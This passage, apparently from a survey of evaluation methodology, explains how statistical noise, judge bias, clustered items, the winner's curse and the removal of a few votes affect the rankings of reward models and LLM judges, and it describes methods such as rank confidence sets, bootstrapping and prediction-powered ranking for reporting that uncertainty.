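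*RankJudge* (2026) avoids the problem of taste by generating pairs of long conversations in which one is clearly worse. Its leaderboard of 21 frontier judges spans nearly 1,200 Elo points, which on the usual scale gives the top judge about a 99.9% chance of beating the bottom one. Several open-weight models rank above proprietary ones. The order stays stable under a different method of selecting pairs or another rating system. This is good evidence that the order isn't an accident of scoring, but it doesn't show that the same judges would be best at predicting voters' preferences or ranking systems.

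### Judges that choose among one system's responses

A judge can also help one system at the time of use, through best-of-N sampling. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, introduced a benchmark called JETTS to test this. They used ten judges with eight language models on maths, code and instruction following. The main task was reranking, where the judge picks one of ten responses. One of the ten is the greedy response, which the model produces by always choosing the most likely next token. The judge's score is

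h = (result with the judge − greedy result) / (best possible result − greedy result).

A score of 0 means the judge did no better than always using the greedy response, and 1 means it always found the best one.

Skywork's 8B and 70B critics are only about 4 points apart on RewardBench, but they scored 0.039 and 0.177 on reranking in JETTS, where 0 matches the greedy response and 1 matches the best possible choice. If the greedy response were right 60% of the time and the best possible choice 80%, the 8B critic would raise accuracy to 60.8% and the 70B critic to 63.5%. Zhou and colleagues think the style cues in RewardBench's pairs partly hide this difference. The ten responses that judges rerank in JETTS all come from the same model. The best conventional reward model they tested scored 0.113 on reranking, ahead of eight of the ten judges.

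The order of the judges depends on the task. In beam search, a judge picks among partial responses as the model writes them. Judges that score well at reranking usually score well at beam search too (Spearman's rho = 0.89). In the third task, refinement, the judge writes a critique and the model revises its response. Among the six judges that could do this, those with higher reranking scores tend to have lower refinement scores (rho = −0.83).

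The scoring rule for refinement probably causes much of that reversal. It divides the refined result by the greedy result or the result of the same judge's reranking, whichever is higher, so a judge that is bad at reranking has a lower baseline to beat. Themis 8B is last on reranking (−0.149) and first on refinement (0.996), but a refinement score below 1 means that its critiques didn't help either. None of the six judges reached 1, so the refinement ranking only shows which judges' critiques fell least short by this measure.

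### When no judge is known to be right

Without human labels, the judge's accuracy is unknown, but the order of systems can still be recoverable. Suppose that a judge marks each response as good or bad. It passes a truly good response with probability g and a truly bad one with probability b. If a share q of a system's responses are good, the judge passes

b + (g − b)q

of them. As long as g is greater than b and both are the same for every system, a higher pass rate always means a higher q. We don't need to know g or b. Geometrically, all the systems lie on a line between b and g, and their order along it is the right one.

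Three grades are harder. Suppose a judge grades two invented systems' responses as bad (0), middling (1) or good (2):

| System | Grades: bad, middling, good | Average grade | True quality if the judge marks half of all good responses as middling | True average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10%, 70%, 20% | 1.10 | 10%, 50%, 40% | 1.30 |
| B | 25%, 45%, 30% | 1.05 | 25%, 15%, 60% | 1.35 |

System A is better if the judge is accurate, but B is better if the judge marks down half of all good responses. Both explanations fit the grades perfectly, so collecting more grades from the same judge won't show which is correct. With three quality levels, each system is a point inside a triangle whose corners are the judge's typical grades for truly bad, middling and good responses. Moving a corner can change which system is better without changing the grades we observe. To rank the systems, we need either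 some labelled responses or an assumption about the judge's mistakes.

Two grades are only a partial solution, because the argument for them assumes the judge treats every system alike. If a judge favours one system, g or b is different for that system, so it may get a higher pass rate than a system with better responses.

Using several judges provides more information. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, give each judge k a reliability γ and estimate it together with the systems' scores s. The probability that judge k prefers system i to system j is

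1 / (1 + exp(−γₖ(sᵢ − sⱼ))).

When two systems' scores differ by 1, a judge with a reliability of 2 prefers the better system 88% of the time, and one with a reliability of 0.2 prefers it 55% of the time. The method finds the scores and reliabilities that best fit all the verdicts, so judges whose verdicts hardly follow the common ranking have less influence on the scores.

In simulations, 95% confidence intervals from this model contained the true score about 95% of the time. Intervals from an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, which treats all judges as equally reliable, contained it less often, and more data made this worse because the intervals narrowed around a biased estimate. The simulations favour the new model because they used data generated from it, but the paper also reports better agreement with human preferences on real data.

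The main limitation is that "reliability" here means agreement with the ranking that the judges jointly produce, rather than with the true ranking. The model also has no term for a judge that favours one system. If most judges overrate Athene-70B, as they did in JuStRank, the joint ranking will place it too high, and a judge that rates it correctly may look less reliable.

Checking one judge against another has the same weakness. It can expose a bad judge, but it can't reveal a mistake that both judges make. Han and Kim looked at 23 pairs of systems for which voters had a clear preference. Haiku and Flash-Lite each got 22 right and got the same pair wrong. Luna gave a clear result on 14 pairs, and only seven of those were right. Luna and Haiku gave the same clear result on eight pairs, seven of them right, so requiring the two to agree would leave 15 pairs undecided.

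Han and Kim recommend using a small set of human labels to find which judge suits the task. The labels should cover the systems to be ranked, because a judge can be accurate overall and still favour one of them.

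## How much reordering chance alone produces

Chance is the easiest cause of a rank change to measure. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard formulas, which treat a benchmark's items as a random draw from a much larger pool and estimate how much a score would change with another draw.

### The standard error of one score

Score each item 1 if the model gets it right and 0 if it doesn't. If the model would get a share p of the whole pool right, an item's score is 1 − p above the average with probability p, and p below it with probability 1 − p. The average squared distance, or variance, is therefore p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p). Averaging n independent items divides the variance by n, so the standard error is

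SE = √(p(1 − p) / n).

Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scored 50.0% on the 160 items in RewardBench 2's Precise instruction following domain. The standard error is √(0.25 / 160) = 0.040, or 4 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval, 1.96 standard errors either way, runs from 42% to 58%.

RewardBench 2's final score is the unweighted average of six domain scores, so its standard error is one sixth of the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. The table shows this calculation for the Skywork model and for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Malik and colleagues rank one place higher.

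| Domain | Prompts | SE, Gemini 2.5 Pro | SE, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Share of Skywork's variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 7% |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 31% |
| Math | 183 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 19% |
| Safety | 450 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 3% |
| Focus | 495 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 1% |
| Ties | 102 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 39% |
| Final score | 1,865 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 100% |

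The Ties row is approximate because the Ties score isn't a plain accuracy. A score that can fall between 0 and 1 varies less than a right-or-wrong score with the same average, so the formula probably overstates the error in Ties. This hardly affects the final result, since the average of the other five domains has a standard error of 1.1 for both models.

The three smallest domains contain 24% of the prompts but account for 89% of the variance in the Skywork model's score. Doubling the number of prompts in Precise instruction following and Ties would take 262 new prompts and cut the score's standard error from 1.18 to 0.95. Adding unlimited Focus prompts would only cut it to 1.17.

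### The gap between two models

Gemini leads the Skywork model by 1.1 points. If their errors were independent, the standard error of the gap would be √(1.11² + 1.18²), or about 1.6 points. Two equally good models would then differ by at least 1.1 points about half the time, so this lead is no evidence that Gemini is better. (Weighting the domains by item count puts the Skywork model ahead by 4.0 points, with a standard error of 1.2, which is hard to put down to chance.)

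But the errors aren't independent, because both models were tested on the same items. If the draw happened to include many hard items, both scores would suffer and the gap would change less than either score. A paired comparison takes this into account by working with the difference between the two models on each item:

SE of the gap = √(variance of the differences / n).

For right-or-wrong items, let b be the number that only model A gets right and c the number that only model B gets right. The gap is (b − c) / n, and its standard error is

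√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n.

Suppose reward model A gets 380 of 475 items right (80%) and reward model B gets 361 (76%). If we treat the two scores as independent, the 4-point gap has a standard error of 2.7 points, so it could easily be luck. But if only A is right on 45 items and only B is right on 26, the standard error is √(71 − 0.8) / 475, or 1.8 points. The gap is then 2.3 standard errors, which passes the usual test for significance. If instead only A is right on 80 items and only B is right on 61, the standard error is 2.5 points and the gap is not significant. Both cases produce the same published scores, so readers can't tell from those scores which one applies.

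Sida Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of language models and found that, on many benchmarks, the paired standard error of a gap was about the same as the standard error of one model's score. The formula gives this result when two models have equal standard errors and a correlation of 0.5 across items. If the same holds for RewardBench 2, the standard error of a gap there is about 1.15 points instead of 1.6. It may not hold exactly for reward models, since all of Wang's data come from models answering questions. Stanford AIMS Lab's item-level results would allow a direct check. Only about 2% of them are fractions, so the formula for right-or-wrong scores should be close.

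The published scores are enough to put a lower bound on the standard error of the gap between Gemini and the Skywork model. If two models' accuracies in a domain differ by 12 points, they must have different results on at least 12% of its items. Adding up these minimums shows that the standard error is at least 0.8 points, however similar the two models are otherwise. Gemini's lead is therefore at most 1.3 standard errors, or 1.6 if Ties contributed no error.

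### How many places would change

With a standard error of 1.15 points for the gap, the chance that a fresh set of items of the same kind reverses two models depends on their true gap:

| True gap | Chance of reversal |
|---|---|
| 0.3 points | 40% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 1.1 | 17% |
| 2.0 | 4% |
| 3.0 | 0.5% |

In the published ranking of 21 models, 18 of the 20 gaps between adjacent models are at most 1.1 points. The leader, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, is 2.0 points ahead of second place, a little under two standard errors.

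The 21 models make 210 pairs. If the published gaps are the true ones, the chances of reversal add up to about 16 reversed pairs, or a Kendall's tau of about 0.85 between the published ranking and a new one. The real tau is probably somewhat lower, because noise spreads scores out, so the true gaps are likely smaller than the published ones.

Chance could easily reorder the middle of the table, where nine models are within two points of each other, but it can't explain the bigger disagreements between benchmarks. For example, sampling noise is much too small to produce the near-zero correlation between RewardBench 2 and PPE Preference, since PPE Preference's 16,038 pairs give it a standard error of only about 0.4 points.

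If all 21 models were equally good, about ten of the 210 pairwise comparisons would still pass a 5% significance test by chance. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's paired method to any number of models and corrects for the number of comparisons. Someone who scans a leaderboard for the largest gap needs this correction, unlike someone who chose two models in advance.

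### Items that share a prompt

The formulas so far assume independent items. Many reward model benchmarks make several items from one prompt, and a model that misunderstands the prompt is likely to get several of them wrong. The items then carry less information than their number suggests. Miller's correction adds the products of the deviations within each group, or cluster, to the variance:

SE² (clustered) = SE² + (1 / n²) × the sum, over all ordered pairs of different items in the same cluster, of (score of one − average) × (score of the other − average).

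The extra term is about zero if the scores within a cluster are unrelated, and each cluster counts as a single item if its scores are identical.

The correction can be large. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that it raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. On MGSM, which has the same 250 maths problems in ten languages, it nearly doubled the standard error, from 0.86 to 1.62.

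RM-Bench makes nine comparisons from each of 1,327 prompts. At 70% accuracy, treating all 11,943 comparisons as independent gives a standard error of 0.42 points. If each prompt's nine results were always the same, the standard error would be 1.3 points. The actual value is somewhere in between, because the nine comparisons reuse the scores of only six responses. With a correlation of 0.3 within a prompt, it would be 0.42 × √(1 + 8 × 0.3), or about 0.8 points.

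M-RewardBench has the same structure as MGSM. It repeats one set of pairs in 23 languages, so its average over languages is much less precise than an average over about 66,000 independent pairs would be. RewardBench 2 avoids this problem within a prompt because it counts the four responses to each prompt as one item.

### Training seeds

The standard error of a benchmark score describes one finished model. Training also involves chance, such as in the order of the data, which developers control with a number called a seed. Retraining with a different seed produces a slightly different reward model.

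Malik and colleagues list two pairs of reward models in which both models had the same starting model, data, learning rate and number of passes. One pair scored 72.6 and 72.1 on RewardBench 2, and the other 60.0 and 58.9. That suggests a standard deviation of about 0.6 points between runs, though two pairs are far too few for a good estimate. Since all four models were scored on the same items, this variation is in addition to the sampling error.

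Chance variation may be larger in other settings. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that, for language models fine-tuned with different seeds, the variation between runs was roughly twice the sampling error of a 1,000-item benchmark. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared 25 reward models that differed only in their seeds. They were about equally accurate on data like their training data but diverged on other data, especially when their pretraining seeds also differed. Two runs with the same score on one benchmark could therefore score differently on a new one.

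A researcher who claims that one training method beats another has to account for random seeds, because a rerun of the same method might have scored a point higher or lower. This applies to many comparisons in reward model research, including Skywork's retraining on cleaned data, which had one run per model. Developers who want to download a particular reward model can ignore seeds, because the model won't change.

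### Judges that change their minds

A conventional reward model normally gives the same response the same score every time. An LLM judge may change its verdict between runs, even at temperature zero, which is supposed to remove randomness from its output. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge 50 pairs of responses ten times each at temperature zero. Its verdicts differed between runs 6.4% of the time, and all the differences were on ten of the pairs. The overall winner was still the same in every run.

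Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, found more variation with GPT-4.1 on 500 prompts. Rerunning the same set-up changed the outcome (win, tie or loss) on 106 prompts (21.2%) but moved the total by only about one point. Random changes would move it by roughly the same amount. If each change were worth half a prompt, as when a win becomes a tie, and went in a random direction, the total would typically move by 0.5 × √106, or about five prompts out of 500 (1%).

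Rerunning a judge several times and averaging the results reduces this noise. It doesn't reduce the variation that comes from which items are in the benchmark, so extra runs help little after the first few. Some judges vary so little between runs that averaging barely helps. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) reports a standard deviation of about 0.1 points for its unmodified judges over five runs. On RewardBench 2, a judge that also used written criteria, which the method generated from different preference data for each run, had a standard deviation of 0.35.

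The judge's instructions are a different kind of variation, because they can shift many verdicts in the same direction. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, splits the variance of a benchmark score into parts. Leaving out the interactions between them, it is

item variance / number of items + prompt variance / number of prompts + judge variance / number of judges.

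Adding items to a benchmark reduces only the error from sampling items. If the benchmark uses one prompt and one judge, the error from choosing them remains while the confidence interval narrows, so the interval misses the true value more often as the benchmark grows.

Messing broke down the variance in three judges' scores on 141 items from a safety benchmark. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance. Differences between judges on particular items added 16.7%, and differences in how the prompt's wording affected each judge added 12.4%. The wording alone accounted for less than 0.5%.

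The 12.4% is the concern for a leaderboard that ranks judges, because the wording affected judges differently, which can change their order. The 43.8% matters when a single judge supplies the labels, as GPT-4 did for RMB and Claude did for the competition by Luo and colleagues. More pairs would make those rankings more precise, but only as measures of agreement with that judge.

### The winner's curse

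The winner's curse affects whole leaderboards as well as a developer's private variants. Although each model's score is right on average, the top score is on average too high, because a model is more likely to come first when the benchmark's items happen to favor it.

Suppose ten reward models all have a true score of 76 on RewardBench 2, each measured with a standard error of 1.15 points, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Half of the error variance is shared, which moves all ten scores together and doesn't affect their order. The other half is independent for each model and has a standard deviation of 1.15 × √0.5, or 0.81. The highest of ten independent normal draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the top model would score about 76 + 1.54 × 0.81, or 77.3, and the bottom model about 74.7. With a hundred models, the top score would be about 78.0.

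Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate this effect on real leaderboards. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI systems can fix problems in software and had results for 173 systems on 500 tasks. The method works as follows:

1. Draw tasks at random from the benchmark, with repeats allowed. They draw N^0.9 of the N tasks, which is 268 out of 500.
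2. Rank all the systems on the drawn tasks.
3. Subtract the winner's score on the full benchmark from its score on the drawn tasks. The difference is the luck that helped it win this draw.
4. Average the difference over 5,000 draws.
5. Multiply by √(268 / 500), because scores on fewer tasks are noisier than the published ones.

The usual version of this method, the bootstrap, draws as many tasks as the benchmark has. That doesn't work well for near-ties, because it treats small gaps in the published scores as real when they may be due to chance. With fewer tasks per draw, the noise is large compared with those gaps, so which of two nearly equal systems scores higher varies from draw to draw.

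The two systems tied for first place had scored 79.2%, which the method lowers to 78.3%. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than this 0.9-point correction. The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws, and the third-place system came first in 26.4%.

Xu and colleagues also tried the method on 13 other leaderboards. The corrections for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and seven of the 14 were above one point. The largest was for a LiveBench test with only 50 tasks. The leader's margin also matters. A leader far ahead of its rivals would have won with average luck, so its score needs little correction.

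The corrections were tested by ranking the systems on half of each benchmark's tasks and scoring the winner again on the other half. Over the 14 benchmarks, the winner's score was off by an average of 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 after it. In simulations with known true scores, the average amount by which the winner's score exceeded its true score fell from 1.41 points to 0.21. The size of the correction depends somewhat on the settings. On SWE-bench Verified, a robustness check gave a correction of between 1.12 and 1.20 points instead of 0.90.

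None of the 14 leaderboards ranks reward models, but the method needs only item-level scores, so it should work for RewardBench 2. The correction there is probably small, because the leader is two points ahead. The winner's curse probably matters more for a developer who trains many variants and reports the best, since variants of one model tend to have similar scores. The method can't correct for variants that never appear on the leaderboard. It also treats the judge's verdicts and the systems' responses as fixed, so it leaves out the variation from running either again.

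### Removing a few votes

Another way to test a ranking is to see how little data must be removed to change it. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) applied this test to leaderboards that use the Bradley–Terry model in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*. Testing the removal of every possible set of votes would take far too long, so they estimate how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models, remove the votes that contribute most, and recalculate the ranking to confirm the change.

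On a Chatbot Arena dataset of 57,477 votes, removing two was enough to replace the top model, GPT-4-0125-preview, with GPT-4-1106-preview. In both votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd or 45th. Surprising results like these have the most influence on a Bradley–Terry score. Most of the other leaderboards were also sensitive:

| Dataset | Who judged | Votes removed to change first place | Share |
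|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| MT-bench | Language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more robust because it has expert judges and 80 carefully written questions. It also compares only six models, which may leave wider gaps between their scores.

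Oyarhoseini and colleagues extended the approach in May 2026 to adding and reversing votes. On the same Chatbot Arena votes, reversing three or adding nine changed first place. Their method needed five removals on Chatbot Arena and 179 on WebDev Arena, compared with two and 18 for Huang and colleagues. Both methods are approximate and can miss smaller sets of votes, so these numbers are upper limits on the minimum number of votes needed.

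They also tried a stricter test, in which the lower-ranked model must end up far enough ahead that the two confidence intervals no longer overlap. This took 13 times as many removals on average. For the models ranked 22nd and 23rd on Chatbot Arena, for example, the number rose from two to 19. Removing 30 votes at random barely affected the overall ranking, and even 30 carefully chosen removals left Kendall's tau at about 0.994.

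The tiny percentages are less alarming than they sound because they describe the worst possible choice of votes. Even a statistically solid lead can depend on a small share of a large dataset. Suppose one model beats another in 20,300 of 40,000 votes. Its lead of 600 votes is three standard errors (√40,000 = 200), yet removing 601 of its wins, or 1.5% of the votes, would reverse the order. The two-vote result does show that the top two models were practically tied, but a standard error would also have shown this.

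The same test is easy to apply to an accuracy benchmark such as RewardBench 2. In its Precise instruction following domain, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 99 items right and Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B got 80, so Gemini got at least 19 items right that the Skywork model got wrong. Removing 12 of those items, 0.6% of the benchmark, would cut Gemini's lead in that domain from 11.9 points to 4.7 and put the Skywork model ahead overall.

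Accuracy benchmarks such as RewardBench 2 are more stable than vote-based leaderboards when a model is removed, because every other model keeps its score. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed the most influential model and all its votes from the Chatbot Arena data, 28 other models changed rank, some by as many as ten places.

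## Methods for reporting uncertainty in ranks

The uncertainty in a model's rank depends on how close the other models' scores are, as well as on the uncertainty in its own score. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) calculated intervals for the scores and ranks of 45 language models from votes by LMArena's users. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score had a 95% interval from 1120 to 1133, and Mistral Medium's had a slightly narrower one, from 1020 to 1032. Gemini's rank interval included only first place, because no other model scored close to it, while Mistral Medium's ran from tenth to twentieth.

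### Why overlapping intervals are a poor test

Two models' scores can differ significantly even when their 95% intervals overlap, although readers often treat overlap as a tie. Suppose both scores have a standard error of s. Their intervals stop overlapping once the gap exceeds 2 × 1.96 × s, or 3.92s. If the errors are independent, the gap has a standard error of 1.41s, so a gap of 2.77s is significant at the 5% level. Requiring the intervals to separate is equivalent to testing at about the 0.6% level. If the two models' results on the same items have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the gap is s, and the intervals separate only when the gap exceeds 3.92 standard errors.

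On RewardBench 2, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B ranks first, with an approximate interval of 82.0 to 86.2, and PGRM ranks fourth, with an approximate interval of 77.9 to 82.1. The intervals just overlap, but the gap of 4.1 points is 2.7 standard errors even if the errors are independent, which is good evidence that the Skywork model is better.

The rule's strictness also happens to reduce false discoveries, which is useful because a leaderboard involves many comparisons. But the size of the reduction depends on how correlated the models are, which is unrelated to the number of comparisons.

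### Building a rank confidence set

A better method starts from the gaps between models:

1. Calculate the gap between every two models and its standard error.
2. Put an interval around each gap, wide enough to allow for the number of comparisons.
3. For a given model, count the others that are clearly better (the whole interval favours them) and clearly worse.
4. The model's best possible rank is 1 plus the number of clearly better models. Its worst possible rank is the total number of models minus the number of clearly worse ones.

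*Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) calls the order of two models "unresolved" if the interval around the gap between them contains zero.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, ranks fifth of the 21 models in the table by Malik and colleagues, with a score of 79.5. The table has no item-level results, but if the models' errors are independent, the standard error of the gap between Gemini and each other model is about 1.6 points. A separate 95% interval for each gap then extends 3.1 points either side. Only the leader is more than 3.1 points ahead of Gemini, and 11 models are more than 3.1 points behind, so Gemini's rank is between 1 + 1 = 2 and 21 − 11 = 10.

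This range is too narrow, because each of the 20 intervals has a 5% chance of missing the true gap. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. At 0.25% each, an interval extends 3.02 standard errors, or 4.84 points. Now no model is clearly better than Gemini and only five are clearly worse, so its range is 1 to 16. (A sixth model is 4.8 points behind and only just escapes.)

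Even this correction is valid only for someone who chose to look at Gemini in advance. It provides what Neuhof and Benjamini call marginal coverage, which means each model's range has a 95% chance of containing its true rank, but a leaderboard full of such ranges probably contains some mistakes. A reader who scans the whole table for a promising model needs simultaneous coverage, which means a 95% chance that all the ranges are right. For 21 models, this requires correcting for all 210 pairs.

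| Standard error of each gap | Separate 95% intervals | Corrected for Gemini's 20 comparisons | Corrected for all 210 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 points (independent errors) | 2 to 10 | 1 to 16 | 1 to 18 |
| 1.15 points (correlation of 0.5) | 3 to 7 | 2 to 11 | 2 to 15 |

The second row shows the possible gain from a paired comparison. The correlation of 0.5 is typical of language models on other benchmarks, but confirming it here would require item-level results.

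Holm's method can detect slightly more differences than Bonferroni's from the same data. It compares the smallest of K p-values with the error rate divided by K, the next with the error rate divided by K − 1, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. In the second row of the table, it would narrow Gemini's range from 2–11 to 2–10 for the 20 comparisons.

All these ranges concern an unlimited supply of similar prompts. On the 1,865 prompts that RewardBench 2 actually contains, Gemini is simply fifth.

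### Bootstrapping the ranks

The bootstrap, which Xu and colleagues adapted to correct winners' scores, avoids the pairwise tests. It ranks the models on thousands of random draws of the items and takes the middle 95% of each model's ranks as its range. Because every draw uses the same items for all the models, the method automatically accounts for the correlation between their scores.

Bootstrap ranges can miss a model's true rank when models are tied or nearly tied. If ten models are equally good, the one that happened to come first will usually rank near the top in each bootstrap resample, so its range will leave out tenth place. In simulations in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, bootstrap ranges meant to contain the true rank 95% of the time did so about 98% of the time when no models were tied, but only 66% when some were. Ranges from pairwise tests with Holm's correction contained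 it at least 98% of the time in both cases.

Xu and colleagues proved that, as the benchmark grows, their method of using smaller draws sorts models into the correct tiers if models within a tier are exactly equal and the tiers are clearly separated. Real models rarely meet these conditions, so the proof supports the method in an idealized case but doesn't guarantee correct tiers on a particular leaderboard.

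The method builds tiers from the top of the leaderboard down, adding each model to the current tier as long as all the rank ranges in that tier still share at least one rank. On SWE-bench Verified, with 80% ranges, both leaders had a range of 1 to 6, and 13 of the 173 systems were in the top tier. The top tier grows to 24 systems with 95% ranges and 29 with 99% ranges, so its size depends heavily on the percentage chosen for the ranges as well as on the systems themselves.

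### Prompts or subjects as the sample

Calculating a rank range requires an assumption about what else the benchmark could have contained. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) shows how much this assumption matters on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The study used results from 15 language models on 57 subjects, with 100 questions from each subject and 100 prompt wordings.

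One study ran paired t-tests with Holm's correction three times, changing only what counted as one observation. When each combination of question and wording counted separately, there were 570,000 observations, and the models were clearly distinguishable. Treating the 100 wordings as the observations gave similar results. When each subject's average counted as one observation, the models' rank ranges overlapped, and any of three models could have been fourth.

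The average scores, and therefore the gaps, were identical in all three analyses, and only the standard errors changed. The ranges based on subjects were wider mainly because the models' relative strengths varied more between subjects than between wordings. The smaller number of subjects wasn't the main reason, since the ranges stayed narrow when the researchers used only 57 wordings. A developer who wants to know how the models would compare on other subjects should therefore use the wider ranges.

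The same calculation works for RewardBench 2, with its six domains as the observations. Gemini 2.5 Pro's leads over Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B average 1.1 points across the domains, with a standard deviation of 11.6, so the standard error is 11.6 / √6, or 4.7 points. That is about three times the standard error from sampling prompts, even if the two models' errors are independent. The overall leader's 4.6-point advantage over Gemini has a standard error of 4.1 points by this method, so it isn't significant either.

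Malik and colleagues chose the six domains deliberately, and six is a very small sample, so these standard errors are only rough. But they show that a ranking can be fairly precise for RewardBench 2's mixture of domains and still provide little information about the ranking on another mixture.

With very large samples, even trivial differences become statistically significant. Neuhof and Benjamini suggest testing whether a gap exceeds a chosen margin instead of zero. With a margin of two percentage points on MMLU, the ranges overlapped in all three analyses. The margin has to be based on the intended use or on a separate part of the data, because choosing it after seeing the ranking would invalidate the error rate.

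### Predicting the rank on a new benchmark

Someone choosing a reward model may want to know where it would rank on the next benchmark, rather than on average. The method in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* gives a prediction interval for this:

1. On each existing task, calculate every model's rank range with pairwise tests.
2. For each model, sort the best ranks from all the tasks, and separately sort the worst ranks.
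3. Cut off a chosen share at the optimistic end of the first list and at the pessimistic end of the second. The two ranks that remain at those ends form the interval.

Let a be the error rate of the task-level ranges and b the total share cut off. If the tasks are independent draws from one population, and the new task comes from the same population, the interval contains the model's true rank on the new task with probability at least 1 − (a + b). The method makes no other assumption about how ranks vary between tasks, but it requires a result for every model on every task.

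Neuhof and Benjamini tested this method on MMLU, building the intervals from 47 subjects and checking them on the other ten. With a = 0.05 and b = 0.5, the guarantee is only 45%, and the intervals met it for all 15 models. A stronger guarantee would have made the intervals wider. Adding more tasks would not narrow them much, because a model whose rank truly varies across tasks would continue to vary. Adding more items per task would reduce only the part of the width that comes from noisy task-level ranges.

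They also applied the method to TabArena, which compares 44 prediction models on 51 datasets. Two of the top models had identical intervals for different reasons. One had an uncertain rank on most datasets, while the other's ranges were narrow on some datasets and wide on others. An interval alone can't distinguish these cases, so the ranges for each task are worth publishing too.

There are too few reward model benchmarks for a strong guarantee. The method needs b to be at least 2 / (N + 1) for N tasks, or the interval covers every rank. For the seven benchmarks in the Skywork comparison, b would be 0.25, and with a = 0.05 the guarantee would be 70%. A 90% guarantee would take 39 benchmarks. QRM-Gemma-2-27B was joint first on RewardBench 2 and last on three other benchmarks, so even its 70% interval would run from first to last among the 24 conventional models. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, which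 was at or near the top on all seven, would have a much narrower interval.

The assumption that the benchmarks are independent is also doubtful. RewardBench and RewardBench 2 come largely from the same team and rank models similarly, so the seven benchmarks provide fewer than seven independent draws.

### Combining human votes with a judge

A different problem for leaderboards built from people's votes is that votes are expensive. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) points out that the top model on Arena's maths leaderboard in October 2026 had a range of ranks from 1 to 29. The paper's method, PP-Rank, uses a judge's cheap verdicts to narrow such ranges and people's votes to correct the judge's bias.

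In an invented example, a judge compares two models on 30,000 prompts and picks model A on 62% of them. On another 1,000 prompts, people pick A 54% of the time and the judge picks it 60% of the time. The judge overrates A by 6 points on these prompts, so subtracting 6 points from 62% gives a corrected estimate of 56%.

This can be more precise than using the votes alone because the votes are needed only to estimate the judge's error, which varies less from prompt to prompt than the votes do if the judge is good. PP-Rank also sets the judge's weight. At the best weight, a correlation of 0.6 between verdicts and votes would reduce the standard error by about a fifth. If the judge is useless, its weight falls to about zero and the method relies on the votes.

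PP-Rank also corrects for how leaderboards choose which models to compare. Arena-style sites may show close or popular models more often, depending on earlier votes. PP-Rank divides each vote's weight by the probability that the site would choose that pair, so a vote on a pair with a 10% chance counts ten times. It then uses the corrected Bradley–Terry scores to calculate simultaneous intervals for all the score gaps, and counts how many models are clearly better and how many are clearly worse than a given model.

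This method requires the site to know the selection probabilities, keep each above some minimum, and let them stabilize over time. The judged prompts and the prompts with votes must also come from the same population. With a large number of votes, the guarantee holds approximately at an evaluation time chosen in advance.

Sargent and colleagues tested PP-Rank on ten language models, with 10,000 votes and 30,000 prompts that only the judge had seen. They compared it with a version that used the same selection weights but no judge:

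| | Votes only | PP-Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Average width of score intervals | 0.341 | 0.276 |
| Average width of rank ranges | 2.07 | 1.87 |
| Runs that recovered the exact order | 28.6% | 35.7% |
| Runs that confirmed a moderately difficult claim, such as "this model is in the top three" | 52.7% | 69.4% |

Even a slight narrowing of the rank ranges can be enough to settle a comparison that was nearly conclusive. In a separate test that directed votes to the models still in contention for first place, PP-Rank correctly confirmed the winner in 74% of runs, compared with 52% using votes alone.

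The votes came from a Skywork-Reward-V2 reward model rather than from people. A judge may find its preferences easier to predict than people's, so the gains on a real leaderboard could be smaller. The result on bias depends less on this choice. When the site mostly compared the current top five models, 90% intervals that ignored the selection probabilities contained the true gap as little as 40% of the time for some pairs, and intervals from the judge alone never contained it for at least one pair.

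The idea should also work for reward model benchmarks with labels from a language model. RMB has GPT-4 labels for all its pairs and human labels for a sample. One could score each reward model against the GPT-4 labels, then subtract the amount by which those labels overstate its score on the human-labelled sample. This correction would directly estimate how much RMB inflates the scores of models trained on GPT-4's preferences, whereas comparisons between benchmarks give only indirect evidence.

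### Checking a leaderboard repeatedly

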